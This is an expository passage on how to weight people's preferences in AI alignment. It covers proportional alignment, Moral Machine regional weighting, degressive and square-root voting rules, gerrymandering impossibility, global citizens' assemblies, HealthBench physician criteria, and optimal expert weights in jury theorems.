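Kim and colleagues start with two familiar conditions. Moving a reply up in people's rankings must never make the model less likely to give it, and the model must respect unanimous preferences. They add two conditions of their own. Let $s(y)$ be the share of people who rank reply $y$ first, and $q(y)$ the probability that the model gives $y$.

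- **Population-proportional alignment** requires $q(y) \ge \alpha\, s(y)$ for every reply, where $\alpha$ is above 0 and at most 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, every group sees its favourite at least half as often as its size would justify.
- **Population-bounded manipulability** limits how likely a group can make its favourite by misreporting its preferences. The limit rises with the group's size and reaches certainty only if the group includes everyone.

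Picking a rater at random and giving that person's favourite reply would meet all four conditions, but it requires knowing everyone's favourite, which comparisons of pairs don't always reveal. Kim and colleagues work out the largest share each reply's supporters could have. People who rank $y$ first prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed the support $y$ gets in its worst contest:

$$u(y) = \min_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z), \qquad q(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}$$

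The three blocs from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, are a best case for the rule. Reply a gets its lowest share of the weight, 0.40, against c. Reply b gets its lowest share, 0.35, against a, and c gets its lowest, 0.25, against b. These shares add up to 1, so each bloc's favourite appears exactly in proportion to the bloc's weight, even though the rule doesn't use information about which bloc anyone belongs to.

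The rule does less well with compromises. If half the raters rank three replies a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, every pairwise comparison is a tie and each reply gets a probability of one third, although nobody ranks b first. Each group's favourite therefore gets one third when the group is half the raters, which is two thirds of its due. The same ties would appear if half the raters ranked the replies b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether b is anyone's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on such comparisons can guarantee groups more than $2/M$ of their due in every case, where $M$ is the number of replies, or one fifth with ten replies.

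Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If 60 per cent of people prefer one reply to the only alternative, majority rule requires the model always to give that reply, while proportional alignment requires it sometimes to give the other. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, $\beta$, and multiply each $u(y)$ by $e^{\beta u(y)}$ before the division. When $\beta$ is zero, the rule stays proportional. As $\beta$ grows, the model comes closer to always giving a reply that a majority prefers to each alternative, if one exists.

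In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard reward-based training chose films that beat a random alternative 78 per cent of the time, but it gave some groups nothing. The proportional rule's choices won only 60 per cent of the time, but it gave every group at least 49 per cent of its due. The results were weaker with a language model. On invented preferences about ten colours, the rule gave the worst-treated group 9 per cent of its due, compared with nothing under direct preference optimisation. On more realistic prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the figure rose from 13 to 14 per cent when replies differed in expertise and from 38 to 50 per cent when they differed in style.

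Giving each opinion its share suits questions of taste better than questions of fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine.

Proportional alignment also copies any imbalance in the pool. If all 80 men in the earlier example prefer one reply and all 20 women prefer another, the women's reply appears 20 per cent of the time. A developer who wanted to match a population that is half female would still need demographic weights. Applying the sortition weights to the comparisons before proportional alignment would make the women's reply appear 50 per cent of the time. With the same weights and ordinary training, the two replies would tie, and one extra man on the panel would decide the result.

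## Weighting by region

Sana and colleagues matched their raters to the adults of one country. A model used worldwide also needs a rule for how much each country should count. Weighting every person equally and weighting every country equally both sound fair, but they can lead to opposite results. The Moral Machine, an online experiment and the best-known attempt to collect moral judgments from the whole world, weighted every answer equally in its worldwide results and every country equally when it grouped countries by their preferences.

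### Forty million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

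The dilemmas tested nine preferences, such as sparing humans over pets, women over men, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers. The strongest were for sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing the young. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The preference for humans over pets was also weaker in the Southern cluster than in the other two.

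The participants were self-selected. Most of those who filled in a survey were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Visitors could play as many sessions of 13 dilemmas as they liked. Of the 130 countries, one supplied 448,125 respondents and another supplied 101. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a later study of the same data, included only people who answered all 13 dilemmas and took part only once. These 51,122 people made less than 2 per cent of the recorded decisions.

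For the worldwide results, Awad and colleagues pooled the decisions, so someone who played ten sessions counted ten times as much as someone who played one. For the clusters, each country counted equally, whatever its size. Three invented countries show how much this matters. X has 50 million inhabitants and 300,000 respondents, who made 13 decisions each. Y has 200 million inhabitants but 20,000 respondents, who also made 13 decisions each. Z has 5 million inhabitants and 100,000 respondents, who made 52 decisions each.

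| What counts equally | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision | 42% | 3% | 56% |
| Each respondent | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Each inhabitant | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Each country | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each of the first three methods gives the most influence to a different country. Counting by inhabitant, which looks the fairest, makes each respondent in Y stand for 10,000 people and each respondent in X for only 167. The average across all 420,000 respondents is then about as precise as one from 32,000 equally weighted people. Counting by inhabitant also can't make Y's respondents typical of Y. If they are mostly young men with good internet connections, a large weight gives that group more influence.

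In the Moral Machine, weights would probably have changed the strength of the main preferences more than their direction. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the US population on age, gender, income and education, only one of the nine effects, the second smallest, was inconsistent with the original results. In every pair of groups they compared, such as men and women or conservatives and progressives, both groups leaned the same way on every preference. But the strength of the preferences decides the result when they conflict, for instance when swerving a car would save two old people and kill a child.

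### Why a minority wins less than its share

In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to turn the answers into a policy for the car. Like the food charity's algorithm, which some of the same researchers later helped to build, their method fits a separate model to each person's answers, here using features such as the number of deaths or the victims' ages. It then averages the models' lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of taking a vote among the models, and the car picks the outcome that scores higher on the average. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) describe the method in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* and examine who wins under it.

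Feffer and colleagues imagine two groups, with everyone in a group having the same preferences. Everyone's preference vector has the same length, so nobody gains influence by caring more, and only the direction of the average vector affects the car's choices. They also assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. If the angle between the two groups' vectors is $\gamma$, the groups disagree about a fraction $\gamma/180°$ of the pairs of outcomes.

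Suppose the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. The average lies between the two vectors, at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin\gamma}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\gamma}$$

and the minority wins a share $\varphi/\gamma$ of the disputes. For a minority of 30 per cent, the results are:

| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
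|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority therefore does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. If its vector is nearly opposite to the majority's, including it mainly shortens the average vector and barely changes its direction. The length of the average doesn't affect what the car does.

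Extra weight can make up for this, but the right amount depends on how much the groups disagree, so a developer can't work it out from population figures alone. To win 30 per cent of disputes, members of the minority would each need a weight of about 1.1 at 60 degrees, 1.4 at 120 degrees and 1.7 at 150 degrees.

Strategic reporting makes matters worse for the minority. Whatever the majority reports, a minority of 30 per cent can turn the average away from it by at most

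$$\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \arcsin\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 25.4°$$

The majority can therefore report a preference shifted 25.4 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's, and the minority's report will pull the average back to exactly where the majority wants it. Neither group can then do better by changing its report, so the majority gets its way in every dispute. This balance exists only if the groups' true preferences are less than 154.6 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

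Feffer and colleagues argue that people needn't conspire for this to happen, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to a website are unlikely to know both, so the case where people answer honestly is probably the better guide to the Moral Machine. The case where they answer strategically would matter more if governments or campaigns told people in their region how to answer.

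The obvious alternatives also have drawbacks. With two uniform groups, taking the median of each component lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using the preferences of one randomly chosen person lets the minority win 30 per cent of disputes on average and removes any reason to lie, but it leaves a great deal to chance if the car's whole policy depends on a single draw.

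### Between one person, one vote and one country, one vote

Many political bodies use a formula somewhere between the two extremes. A simple family of formulas gives country $i$, with $n_i$ inhabitants, a weight

$$w_i \propto n_i^{\,c}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1$$

With $c=1$ every person has the same weight, and with $c=0$ every country has the same total weight. Values of $c$ in between make the weights degressively proportional, which means that a larger country has more weight in total but less per inhabitant.

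The European Union's treaties require that smaller countries get more seats per person in the European Parliament, with a minimum of 6 and a maximum of 96 per country. They don't set a formula, and governments negotiate the numbers. Since the 2024 election, Germany has had 96 of the 720 seats, Denmark 15 and Malta 6. There are about 870,000 Germans per seat, 400,000 Danes and 93,000 Maltese.

Another option is $c=\tfrac12$, the square-root rule, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. Here is how the total weight would be divided if these three countries were the only ones:

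| Rule | Germany (83.4m people) | Denmark (6.0m) | Malta (0.56m) | Weight of one Maltese person, if a German has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 92.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 1 |
| European Parliament seats | 82.1% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 9.3 |
| Square root of population | 74.1% | 19.9% | 6.1% | 12.2 |
| One country, one vote | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 149 |

One argument for the Parliament's formula is that a small country needs several seats so that more than one of its parties can be present. This doesn't carry over well to rating chatbot replies, because recruitment and weighting are separate decisions. A developer who wants to know what Maltese people think should recruit enough of them for a reliable estimate, but can still give that estimate a weight of 0.6 per cent. Likewise, about a third of the participants in OpenAI's survey lived in the United States, but OpenAI could have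 reweighted the results by population afterwards.

### Where the square root comes from

Penrose's rule applies to two-stage voting. People in each country vote yes or no, and a delegate then casts the country's whole weight for the side that won there. One person's vote matters only if it decides the national result and the country's vote then decides the final result.

Suppose everyone votes as if tossing a fair coin, independently of everyone else. In a country with an odd number $n$ of voters, one person decides the result if the other $n-1$ split evenly. The probability of that is

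$$\binom{n-1}{\frac{n-1}{2}}\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

If every inhabitant voted, the chance of being decisive at home would be about 1 in 11,400 for a German and 1 in 940 for a Maltese person. The Maltese person's chance is 12.2 times the German's, which is the square root of the ratio of the two populations. For the two to have equal influence overall, Germany must therefore be decisive 12.2 times as often as Malta in the final vote. Strictly, the rule applies to the countries' power, as measured by the Banzhaf index. Weights match power well only with many countries and a suitable threshold for winning. With these three countries and a simple majority, Germany's 74.1 per cent of the weight would win every vote.

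The derivation depends heavily on the assumption that votes are independent coin tosses. People in the same country share news, schools and arguments, so their opinions move together. If a country's level of support is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance of an even split among the others is exactly $1/n$. Under this assumption, a German is 149 times less likely to be decisive than a Maltese person, and equal influence requires giving countries power in proportion to population. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the two assumptions on American and European elections and found that the chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to $1/n$.

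The argument for using the square root for AI assumes that people's opinions are like independent coin tosses. If they were, regions would have no distinctive views to represent. The Moral Machine's clusters suggest that regions do have such views, which would make the argument weak.

The square-root rule also has no obvious use where there are no delegates. A reward model can learn from every rater directly, and equal weights already treat a German and a Maltese rater alike. Square-root weights would correct no imbalance between them and would make the Maltese rater count 12 times as much as the German one.

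### When most regions outvote most people

Under one country, one vote, a bare majority in Denmark and another in Malta could overrule all of Germany. Those two majorities total about 3.3 million people, less than 4 per cent of the three countries' combined population of 90 million.

Weighting regions by population makes such reversals less extreme but doesn't prevent them. Suppose five regions of 20 million people each, and therefore of equal weight, vote on whether a chatbot should discuss a sensitive topic. In three regions 55 per cent of people are in favour, and in the other two only 10 per cent are. The proposal wins by three regions to two, although 37 million people support it and 63 million oppose it, because the count treats a region's narrow majority as if everybody there agreed.

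The result can also depend on where the boundaries run. In elections, drawing them to favour one side is called gerrymandering. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether any way of combining rankings is immune to it, and sets four conditions:

- **Representative consistency:** divide people into groups in any way, combine the rankings within each group, replace each member's ranking with the group's, and combine again by the same rule. The result must be the same as combining everyone's original rankings at once.
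- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective.
- **Anonymity:** the result depends on which rankings people submit and not on who submits them.
- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all options alike, so swapping two options in everyone's ranking swaps them in the result.

Mori allows ties in rankings and proves that no rule meets all four conditions when there are four or more options. The proof assumes a countably infinite supply of possible people, though every group that actually votes is finite. For preferences over gambles, three options are enough for this impossibility, and the supply of people need not be infinite.

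The proof starts from a 2008 result by the economist Christopher Chambers, which implies that a rule with these properties can respond only to which rankings are present, not to how many people hold each one. A million people who agree then count no more than one dissenter. This is already a serious drawback, and with four options even such rules do not have all the properties.

To see how, take options w, x, y and z, and combine the ranking w, x, y, z with its exact reverse. Neutrality means that w must tie with z, and x with y. One possibility is that all four tie, in which case any ranking and its reverse must cancel out in the same way. Now consider three people:

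1. The first ranks w, x, y, z, the second y, z, w, x, and the third x, w, z, y. The second and third rankings are exact opposites, so if those two people form a group, it reports a four-way tie. Adding the first person leaves the tie in place, because under Chambers's result a tie that a ranking helped to produce absorbs that ranking.
2. Group the first two people instead. Both put w above x and y above z, and swapping w with y and x with z turns one ranking into the other. The group must therefore put w and y, tied, above x and z, also tied.
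3. This group ranks w above z, and so does the third person. By weak Pareto, the final result must too, which contradicts the four-way tie.

Similar regroupings rule out the other two possibilities.

Rules that meet all four conditions exist when there are three options or fewer, but they aren't much use. One of them ties every option that is anybody's favourite for first place. With two options, the collective has a preference only if everybody has that same preference.

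The Borda rule fails representative consistency even with three people. Suppose the first likes x best and is indifferent between y and z, the second is indifferent between all three, and the third likes y best and is indifferent between x and z. If tied options share their points, x and y tie with 3.5 each. But if the first two people form a region, their combined ranking puts x first, with y and z tied. Both are counted as having that ranking, so x wins by 4.5 to 3. If the second and third form the region instead, y wins by the same score. The winner therefore depends on which region includes the indifferent person, even though that person has no preference between x and y.

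Unequal weights don't prevent gerrymandering. For gambles over three or more options, Mori shows that representative consistency conflicts with a stronger Pareto condition, under which the collective must prefer an option if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The proof doesn't assume anonymity or neutrality, so it also covers rules that weight people unequally. Adding up people's normalised utilities meets the stronger condition whenever everyone has a positive weight, so it stays open to gerrymandering whatever positive weights the developer chooses.

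A developer can get around the theorem fairly simply by passing on more than a ranking from each region. In the Borda example, the first region's totals are 3 points for x and 1.5 each for y and z. Adding the third person's points gives x and y 3.5 each again, and any other grouping leads to the same totals. The training loss that Sana and colleagues use is also a sum over raters, so grouping raters changes nothing as long as each keeps the same weight. Grouping can again change the result if the developer trains one model per region and has each model vote for its top-ranked reply.

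Weighting by region requires someone to define the regions. They could group France with its European neighbours or, as in the Moral Machine's clusters, with Latin America, and that choice could change which option wins.

### A lottery for the whole world

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants an assembly of ordinary people from around the world to deliberate about AI. She and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, use a problem from game theory to argue for it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay published in September. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare because the others might leave first. Similarly, the United States and China might both prefer a slower race, but each fears that the other would keep racing. Landemore and Tang think each country would need a way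 to verify what the other is doing, and a witness that both trust. Evaluators working for the AI companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already argued for choosing members by lottery, citing an online pilot for a global climate assembly in 2021. A first lottery picked 100 places on the map, favouring densely populated ones. Local organisations then found candidates there, and a second lottery chose among them so that the members roughly matched the world's population on traits such as age and gender.

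A lottery like this still involves weights. If everyone on Earth had the same chance, an assembly of 100 would have on average about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. All but about 20 countries have fewer than about 82 million people, so each would average less than one seat. Malta's chance of having a member would be under 1 per cent. If Asia, Africa, Europe, the Americas and Oceania had 20 seats each instead, someone in Oceania would be about 100 times as likely to be chosen as someone in Asia.

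Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a single transnational assembly and a set of regional panels as separate options. Regional panels guarantee each region a hearing, but if each panel reports a single conclusion, the overall result again depends on where the regional boundaries are drawn.

The right weights also depend on what the assembly is for. Giving everyone an equal chance of a seat makes sense if the assembly is meant to find out what humanity wants. But Landemore and Tang want it to be a witness that the American and Chinese governments both trust, and American officials may not trust a body with 4 American and 17 Chinese members. Equal numbers from the two countries might reassure both governments, but an American would then be about four times as likely as a Chinese person to get a seat. One set of weights seems unlikely to serve both purposes.

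Some critics reject the lottery itself. *The Nation*'s "Can We Save Democracy?" reviews Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, which proposes replacing elected politicians, and concludes that the plan would take the democracy out of democracy. This objection is weaker for a global assembly, since there are no global elections to replace, but it would be stronger if the assembly could bind elected governments.

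Timing is another worry. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an early assembly on AI to a climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later. People could then have cited its conclusions for decades. The post also predicts that AI safety won't come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. If so, a proportional lottery would fill most seats with people who have other concerns. Favouring certain regions for this reason, as supporters of a slowdown might want to, would defeat the purpose of consulting people, because the weights would be chosen to get a particular answer.

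*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether institutions acted legitimately. These narrower tasks suit a slow body of amateurs better than deciding from month to month how fast AI should advance.

Landemore doubts there is time to start with a full assembly. A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed beginning with a chatbot consultation that could reach hundreds of millions of people in a week. Live online deliberation would follow, then national and local assemblies, and finally a global assembly that could ratify or replace the earlier results. The outcome would have moral and political force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

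The first stage would repeat the Moral Machine's problem on a larger scale, because chatbot users aren't a random sample of humanity. Landemore concedes that this would limit its legitimacy. The models that summarise the answers may also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to understate how much moral views vary around the world. Landemore therefore suggests reporting results by region so that, for example, a Western emphasis on individual privacy doesn't hide the emphasis on development and national control of data more common in Africa and India.

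Some evidence suggests that a global assembly is feasible. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting one up, with climate as its first subject. Democracy Without Borders describes an assembly of 105 people that agreed on proposals about food and climate. Neither case tests whether two rival governments would trust such a body on national security.

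### One result or several

If regions disagree, a developer could also give each region its own default instead of looking for the right weights. How much this helps depends on how sharply the regions differ. Suppose one region has 60 million people and another has 40 million. If 80 per cent of the first want blunt replies and 80 per cent of the second want gentle ones, a single blunt default suits 56 million people, while separate defaults suit 80 million. If the shares are 55 per cent instead of 80, a single blunt default suits 51 million and separate defaults suit 55 million, which may not justify maintaining two defaults.

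Even with separate defaults, 20 million people in the first case get a style they don't want. For something as personal as tone, a setting that each user can change would suit people better than any regional default. Regional defaults make more sense when people in a region have to share one policy, as they do with cars on the same roads.

Regional defaults make less sense when the effects cross borders. A region that allows its chatbots to help with computer intrusion puts people everywhere at risk, so people elsewhere have a claim to have their preferences counted. A self-driving car that went from Denmark to France would move from the Western cluster to the Southern one, and under regional defaults it would then give more weight to the ages of the people in front of it.

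Whether separate regional defaults are acceptable depends partly on what one thinks morality is. *The Relativistic Car* describes relativists as holding that when two cultures disagree about whether an action is right, each culture's belief is correct for its own members. Universalists hold that the action is right for both or wrong for both. Separate defaults follow naturally from relativism. A universalist can accept them for other reasons, such as uncertainty about who is right or respect for each society's procedures, but not on the grounds that both societies are correct.

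The Moral Machine experiment is a hard case for regional defaults. Awad and colleagues found that participants from countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters, so a car that followed local opinion would favour executives over homeless people most strongly where inequality was greatest. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction based on personal features. That rule would also forbid sparing children over old people, which was one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment.

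## Weighting by expertise

Germany's ethics commission was a small appointed panel, and its rule overrode a preference that most Moral Machine players shared. OpenAI relied on experts even more heavily for HealthBench, its May 2025 test of how well language models answer health questions. Only physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The 262 physicians involved had practised in 60 countries. They covered 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), which compares medical tests for AI.

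### How physicians' points become a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something the reply should contain, and negative points penalise a fault. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three criteria for scoring replies to someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for advising the person to text less and call more. It loses 5 if it doesn't say which symptoms need professional help. If these were the only criteria, a reply with good posture advice but nothing about texting or warning signs would score (9 − 5)/15, or 27 per cent. If the physician had set the penalty at 10, the same reply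 would score −7 per cent.

These points weight criteria rather than people, but the physician who sets them decides how much a warning matters compared with practical help. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews. Physicians had written 85 per cent of these criteria for a single conversation each, and the rest came from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria that several physicians had validated.

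Averaging also changes how much each criterion counts. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out that every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. Conversations in the Google study had between 2 and 48 criteria, so a criterion on a short list can affect the overall result far more than one with the same points on a long list.

### How far the physicians agreed

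To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Physicians marked a criterion as met 77 per cent of the time, and two people who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would still agree in about 65 per cent of cases, against 78 per cent for the physicians.

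Giving some physicians more weight than others would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

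Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, about 70 per cent were normative, meaning they concerned what a reply ought to be like. Physicians disagreed most often on whether a reply sought enough context (30 per cent of cases), then on emergency referrals (26 per cent). A referral involves both a medical judgment about how likely an emergency is and a view about how many needless hospital visits are acceptable to catch one emergency in time.

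The choice of experts matters too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, notes that HealthBench includes no guidelines specific to China, despite its physicians' wide experience. It also describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning points for one quality can offset a failure in another.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, for tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT and 48.1 on its own. Physicians' answers, written with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. Physicians may be better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, or the criteria may reward more thoroughness than physicians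 consider necessary. Either way, a developer who weighted contributors by their scores on this test would have to give the model more weight than the physicians.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison, physicians also preferred a newer model's answers to those written by physicians. By then physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, but patients had written none of the criteria. More than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, or almost 900,000 for each physician in OpenAI's network.

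### The weights that make a group most accurate

The theory behind expert weights concerns yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the central formula in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman give the same formula in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) and work through several small groups.

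Let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ answers correctly, whichever answer is correct. Assume that people's errors are independent and that, before anyone votes, both answers are equally likely. After the vote, the odds that "yes" is correct are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ voting yes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\times \prod_{i \text{ voting no}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

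Each vote for "yes" multiplies the odds by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for "no" divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so "yes" is more likely to be correct exactly when its supporters have the larger total of

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Choosing the likelier answer after every possible pattern of votes gives the highest overall accuracy, so these weights are optimal.

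An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20 (using natural logarithms), and a layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41. The expert outvotes five laypeople who agree, because their combined weight is 2.03, but not six, whose combined weight is 2.43. Both results are close, and when five laypeople oppose the expert, the expert is right only 54 per cent of the time. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and anyone who does worse has a negative weight, because the opposite of what they say is right more than half the time.

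A person's influence depends on who else is in the group, even though their weight doesn't. Shapley and Grofman consider three people with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The third person's weight exceeds the other two weights combined, so under the best rule that person decides alone and is right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a simple majority. If the first person's accuracy rises to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule, and the third person has only as much influence as each of the others, with the same weight as before.

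Laypeople can also make a group's decisions more accurate than those of an expert deciding alone. Suppose a group has two experts who are each right 90 per cent of the time and three laypeople who are each right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than one expert alone, but a vote with optimal weights is right 92.7 per cent of the time. Under those weights, the experts decide the outcome if they agree, and a majority of the laypeople decides it if the experts disagree.

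### Misjudged accuracy and shared errors

A developer has to estimate each person's accuracy. An expert who answers 45 of 50 test questions correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.96, so the right weight could be anywhere from three to eight times a layperson's. If the developer assumes an accuracy of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.8, the expert outvotes five laypeople who all disagree with them, although the laypeople are right in about 65 per cent of such cases. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) considers weights with an upper limit because the optimal weights can be problematic in real life.

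If no test exists, other people have to judge who is competent, and their own competence limits how well they can do it. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge with accuracy $p_j$ who perceives an expert's accuracy $p_e$ as

$$p_j\,p_e + (1-p_j)(1-p_e)$$

A judge with an accuracy of 0.6 would estimate the expert's accuracy as 0.58 instead of 0.9, and the layperson's as 0.52 instead of 0.6. The resulting weights are 0.32 and 0.08, so the expert counts as much as about four laypeople instead of more than five. Poor judges who are still right more often than not therefore recognise who is better but underestimate the difference. A judge who is usually wrong gives the expert a negative weight.

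The philosopher Franz Dietrich shows that the developer doesn't need to estimate people's accuracy if they report how confident they are instead of just voting. Someone who gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 then contributes log odds of 2.20, and someone who gives it 0.55 contributes 0.20. This gives a layperson more weight on a question where they have good evidence, but it also rewards overconfidence, because anyone who reports 0.99 gets more than twice the weight of someone who reports 0.9.

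Shared errors distort the result even more. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) calls independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the formula. Five independent experts with accuracies of 0.9 have a total weight of 10.99, so outvoting them would take 28 independent laypeople with accuracies of 0.6. But if all five experts rely on the same guideline and are wrong whenever it is wrong, their agreement is no better evidence than one expert's opinion, and six of those laypeople should outvote them. The same applies to laypeople who all rely on the same website.

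Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose errors are correlated as a bloc. The developer finds the best rule within the bloc, works out how often the bloc is right under that rule, and gives the whole bloc the corresponding weight. This assumes the developer knows whose errors are correlated. A larger majority can also be less reliable than a smaller one. In another of their examples, one of three advisers is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the best rule is to follow a majority of two but reject a unanimous verdict.

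Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters notoriously violate independence, and prove under weaker assumptions that large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible. In *Jury Theorems* (2016) they argue that independence and competence are in tension. If misleading evidence makes voters err together, their votes may be independent given that evidence. But each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the group less accurate. This is a problem for panels of specialists, because their shared training makes them more accurate on most questions but gives them a common source of error on others.

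### Why the formula is silent on values

Nitzan and Paroush assumed that people have the same objectives and differ only in their ability to pursue them. Two physicians who want a patient to live as long as possible can disagree about which drug will achieve that, and one may be more reliable than the other. But if the patient would rather have three good years than five in hospital, the physicians' record at predicting survival is no basis for deciding whose preference should prevail, so there is no $p$ to put into the formula.

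A developer could define the correct answer. Shapley and Grofman mention one possible definition, which is whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. Competence then means representing majority opinion well. That could be useful for choosing a small panel to stand in for a large public, but it is a very bad way to weight the public itself. If 40 per cent of people want a chatbot to decline to recommend a political party and everyone votes sincerely, a randomly chosen voter has a $p$ of 0.6 on that question, but everyone in the minority is wrong by definition. Weighting people by how often they side with the majority would give consistent dissenters negative weights, so their votes would count for the other side.

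Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers. If so, some people may be better at finding them, and the formula would apply in principle. But people don't agree on what the correct answers are, so the developer would have to choose moral experts by their agreement with the developer's own views, or by credentials whose relevance is disputed.

### Extra votes for the educated

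John Stuart Mill thought that everyone should have a say in government but not an equal one. In 1859 he suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a skilled labourer should have two, a foreman perhaps three, and a lawyer, physician or clergyman five or six. He objected to giving extra votes for property, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he wanted voluntary examinations so that poor people could earn extra votes too. He also held that the educated must not have enough votes to pass laws in their own class interest against everybody else. The physician's five or six votes happen to be close to 5.4, the ratio of the log-odds for an expert who is right with probability 0.9 to those for a layperson who is right with probability 0.6.

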